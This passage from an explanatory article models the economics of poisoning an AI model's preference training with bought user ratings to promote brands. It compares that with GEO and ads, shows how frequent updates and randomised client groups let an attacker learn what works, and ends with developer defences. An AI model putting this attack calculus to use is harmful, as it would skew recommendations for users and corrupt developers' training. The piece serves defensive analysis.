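Making a model familiar with a brand name doesn't always help the brand either. In another of their experiments, GPT-5.4 nano ranked internet providers from short descriptions, with or without the brand names. With the names included, Spectrum reached the top three 33 percentage points less often, and Google Fiber 12 points more often. An attacker would have to train the model to associate the brand with something good, which is harder to do through ratings than getting the brand mentioned.

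### Subtracting the next best route

Suppose the mattress company instead spent its $4,700 on three months of GEO, which is close to the top price for such a service on Chinese shopping sites. If GEO has a 60% chance of raising recommendations by five points in the half of answers that use retrieval, it brings in $72,000 on average, or $67,300 after the fee. Ads would earn much less. At $4 a click, $4,700 buys 1,175 visits, and if 2% of visitors buy a mattress, the company clears another $4,700.

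| | Pillow company | Mattress company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from changing the weights | $1,800 | $24,000 |
| Cost of the attack | −$4,700 | −$4,700 |
| What GEO would have earned | −$700 | −$67,300 |
| Expected gain, $G$ | −$3,600 | −$48,000 |

The mattress company would profit from poisoning the model, but it would make $48,000 less than it would from GEO. More valuable sales make both routes more profitable, so a high profit margin alone is no reason to prefer changing the weights. With these numbers, a poisoned preference would have to last nine months to match three months of GEO.

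However, the mattress company could pay for both GEO and poisoning, since they mostly affect different answers. Once it has bought GEO, $B$ becomes what a second GEO package would add, which may be very little. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a topic with 20 posts on one website got only about five times as many citations as a topic with one post. Tang and colleagues found that clients with more articles were no more likely to appear in answers. If a second package adds nothing, poisoning is worth $19,300 to the company, as long as it isn't worried about getting caught.

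This narrows the prediction, based on email spam, that sellers won't try to change the weights while an easier route is open. The prediction should still hold for most sellers. The most likely exception is a company that makes a high profit on each sale, has little reputation to lose, and has already gained all it can from retrieval.

### Varying the chance of success, duration and update frequency

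Here is the expected gain after the cost of the attack, with the next best route set at zero.

| Change to the example | Pillow company | Mattress company |
|---|---|---|
| None (20% chance, three months) | −$2,900 | $19,300 |
| Effect lasts one month | −$4,100 | $3,300 |
| Effect lasts a year | $2,500 | $91,300 |
| 2% chance of success | −$4,500 | −$2,300 |
| 50% chance of success | −$200 | $55,300 |
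| Model answers 2% of questions without retrieval | −$4,600 | −$3,700 |
| Developer uses one rating in 1,000 | −$26,900 | −$4,700 |

The pillow company loses money in every case except the one where the effect lasts a year. The mattress company could make a lot or lose everything it spent, and it can't know in advance which is more likely.

Frequent updates shorten the effect of an attack, because honest users' ratings start to undo it at the next update. But they also let the attacker learn what works. Suppose a model updates every week, each week's ratings cost the mattress company $1,200, and the effect disappears unless the company renews it. A successful week is worth $10,000. If the company can't see results, it might pick a method with a 20% chance of working and stick with it. After paying for the ratings, it would earn an average of $800 a week, or $40,000 over 50 weeks.

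If the company can see results, it can drop a method that fails and try another the next week. On average it wastes four weeks before finding one that works, then makes $8,800 a week for the other 46, or about $400,000. Seeing results makes the attack ten times as valuable. This assumes each new method has an independent 20% chance of working. If none works, the company can at least give up after a few weeks.

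The pillow company still gains nothing from frequent updates, because a successful week earns it $750 and costs $1,200. Frequent updates are most attractive to sellers whose sales are valuable and whose customers consult a model that is retrained often. A cloud database company is a more likely example than a pillow company, because programmers ask coding assistants which database to use and may then pay for it for years.

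### Attackers usually choose simple methods

The evidence so far fits these calculations. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 companies that sell GEO or related services, with prices starting at $29 a month in the English-language market and $280 a year in China. Most monitor AI answers and write content, and some also post it for clients. None of the services surveyed involved rating chatbots' answers. One Chinese vendor says it posts on "model-weight platforms", which probably means websites that assistants weight heavily when they search.

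Criminals have also chosen easier routes. Scammers put false phone numbers on hacked websites, and the hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 got in through a fake job interview. Even the companies that tried to change what assistants remember mostly used free, ready-made code.

The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter with false votes are the best counterexample, but they could quickly see whether this more complicated method was working.

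This record is somewhat biased toward simple attacks because they are easier to find. A fake support number stays on a web page where researchers can see it, while a preference planted by poisoning looks like the model's ordinary output. The record is therefore strong evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that nobody is using complicated ones.

### What would tip the balance

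Changing the weights would be worth much more if AI agents bought things without searching. Suppose agents made 200,000 purchases a month and chose the brand from memory. If they picked the pillow company five percentage points more often, it would make 10,000 extra sales, worth $300,000 a month instead of $3,000. Most shopping agents will probably have to visit a shop to check the price and stock, and what they find there could change their choice. Coding agents are more exposed, because some of them install packages without looking them up first.

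Stricter filters on retrieval would make poisoning more attractive by making GEO less effective. DeepSeek didn't cite any of the articles in Liu and colleagues' main experiment. If other assistants became as selective, and the chance of a GEO campaign working fell from 60% to 10%, the mattress company would expect only $7,300 from GEO after the fee. It would expect $12,000 more than that from poisoning. Companies could still buy ads, but OpenAI reviews ads before they run and may require advertisers to verify their accounts. Sellers who can't pass those checks have the most reason to look for another way to promote their products through assistants.

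A marketing agency could reduce costs by working for many clients at once. If 50 clients shared the accounts and the planning, each would pay about $1,700, slightly less than the pillow company's expected $1,800. But each account would have to submit 1,000 ratings instead of 20. If the developer ignored each account's ratings after the twentieth, the agency would need new accounts for every client, and each client's cost would rise to about $2,700. A developer who caught one client's campaign would also probably have found the other 49, because they would share the same accounts.

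Unlike a single seller, an agency could also test whether its ratings work. With 50 clients, it could pick 25 at random, submit ratings for only those, and see whether their brands rose more than the others after the next release. A developer's own changes would affect both groups, so a large difference would be decent evidence that the ratings had worked. This would partly solve the problem of proof, and the agency could then honestly sell the service to others.

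### How developers can change the sum

A developer only has to make poisoning less profitable than the alternatives, not impossible. The effects in the table are illustrative, but they show which part of the formula each defence changes for the mattress company.

| Defence | Assumed effect | Expected profit before costs | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $24,000 | $4,700 |
| Search the web for most shopping questions | 10% answered without retrieval | $4,800 | $4,700 |
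| Compare recommendations before each release | Chance of success falls to 5% | $6,000 | $4,700 |
| Restore an older checkpoint within a month | Effect lasts one month | $8,000 | $4,700 |
| Accept five ratings per account | 4,000 accounts needed | $24,000 | $7,700 |
| Verify accounts more strictly | Each account costs $20 | $24,000 | $23,700 |

Several moderate defences can work better than one strong one because their effects multiply. Searching more often, comparing recommendations and restoring an older checkpoint would together cut the expected profit from $24,000 to $400. A limit on ratings does little when accounts cost $1, but combined with strict verification it would raise the attacker's costs to almost $84,000.

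Searching more often sends attackers back to retrieval, where one planted page is sometimes enough. The developer may still be better off, because it can block a bad page in minutes and the page's address shows where the false claim came from.

Developers with fast training loops could also make it harder for attackers to see results by delaying each rating by a random number of days. An attacker who tried a new method every week would no longer know which one had caused a change. But the ratings would be older by the time the developer used them, which would defeat much of the purpose of a fast loop.
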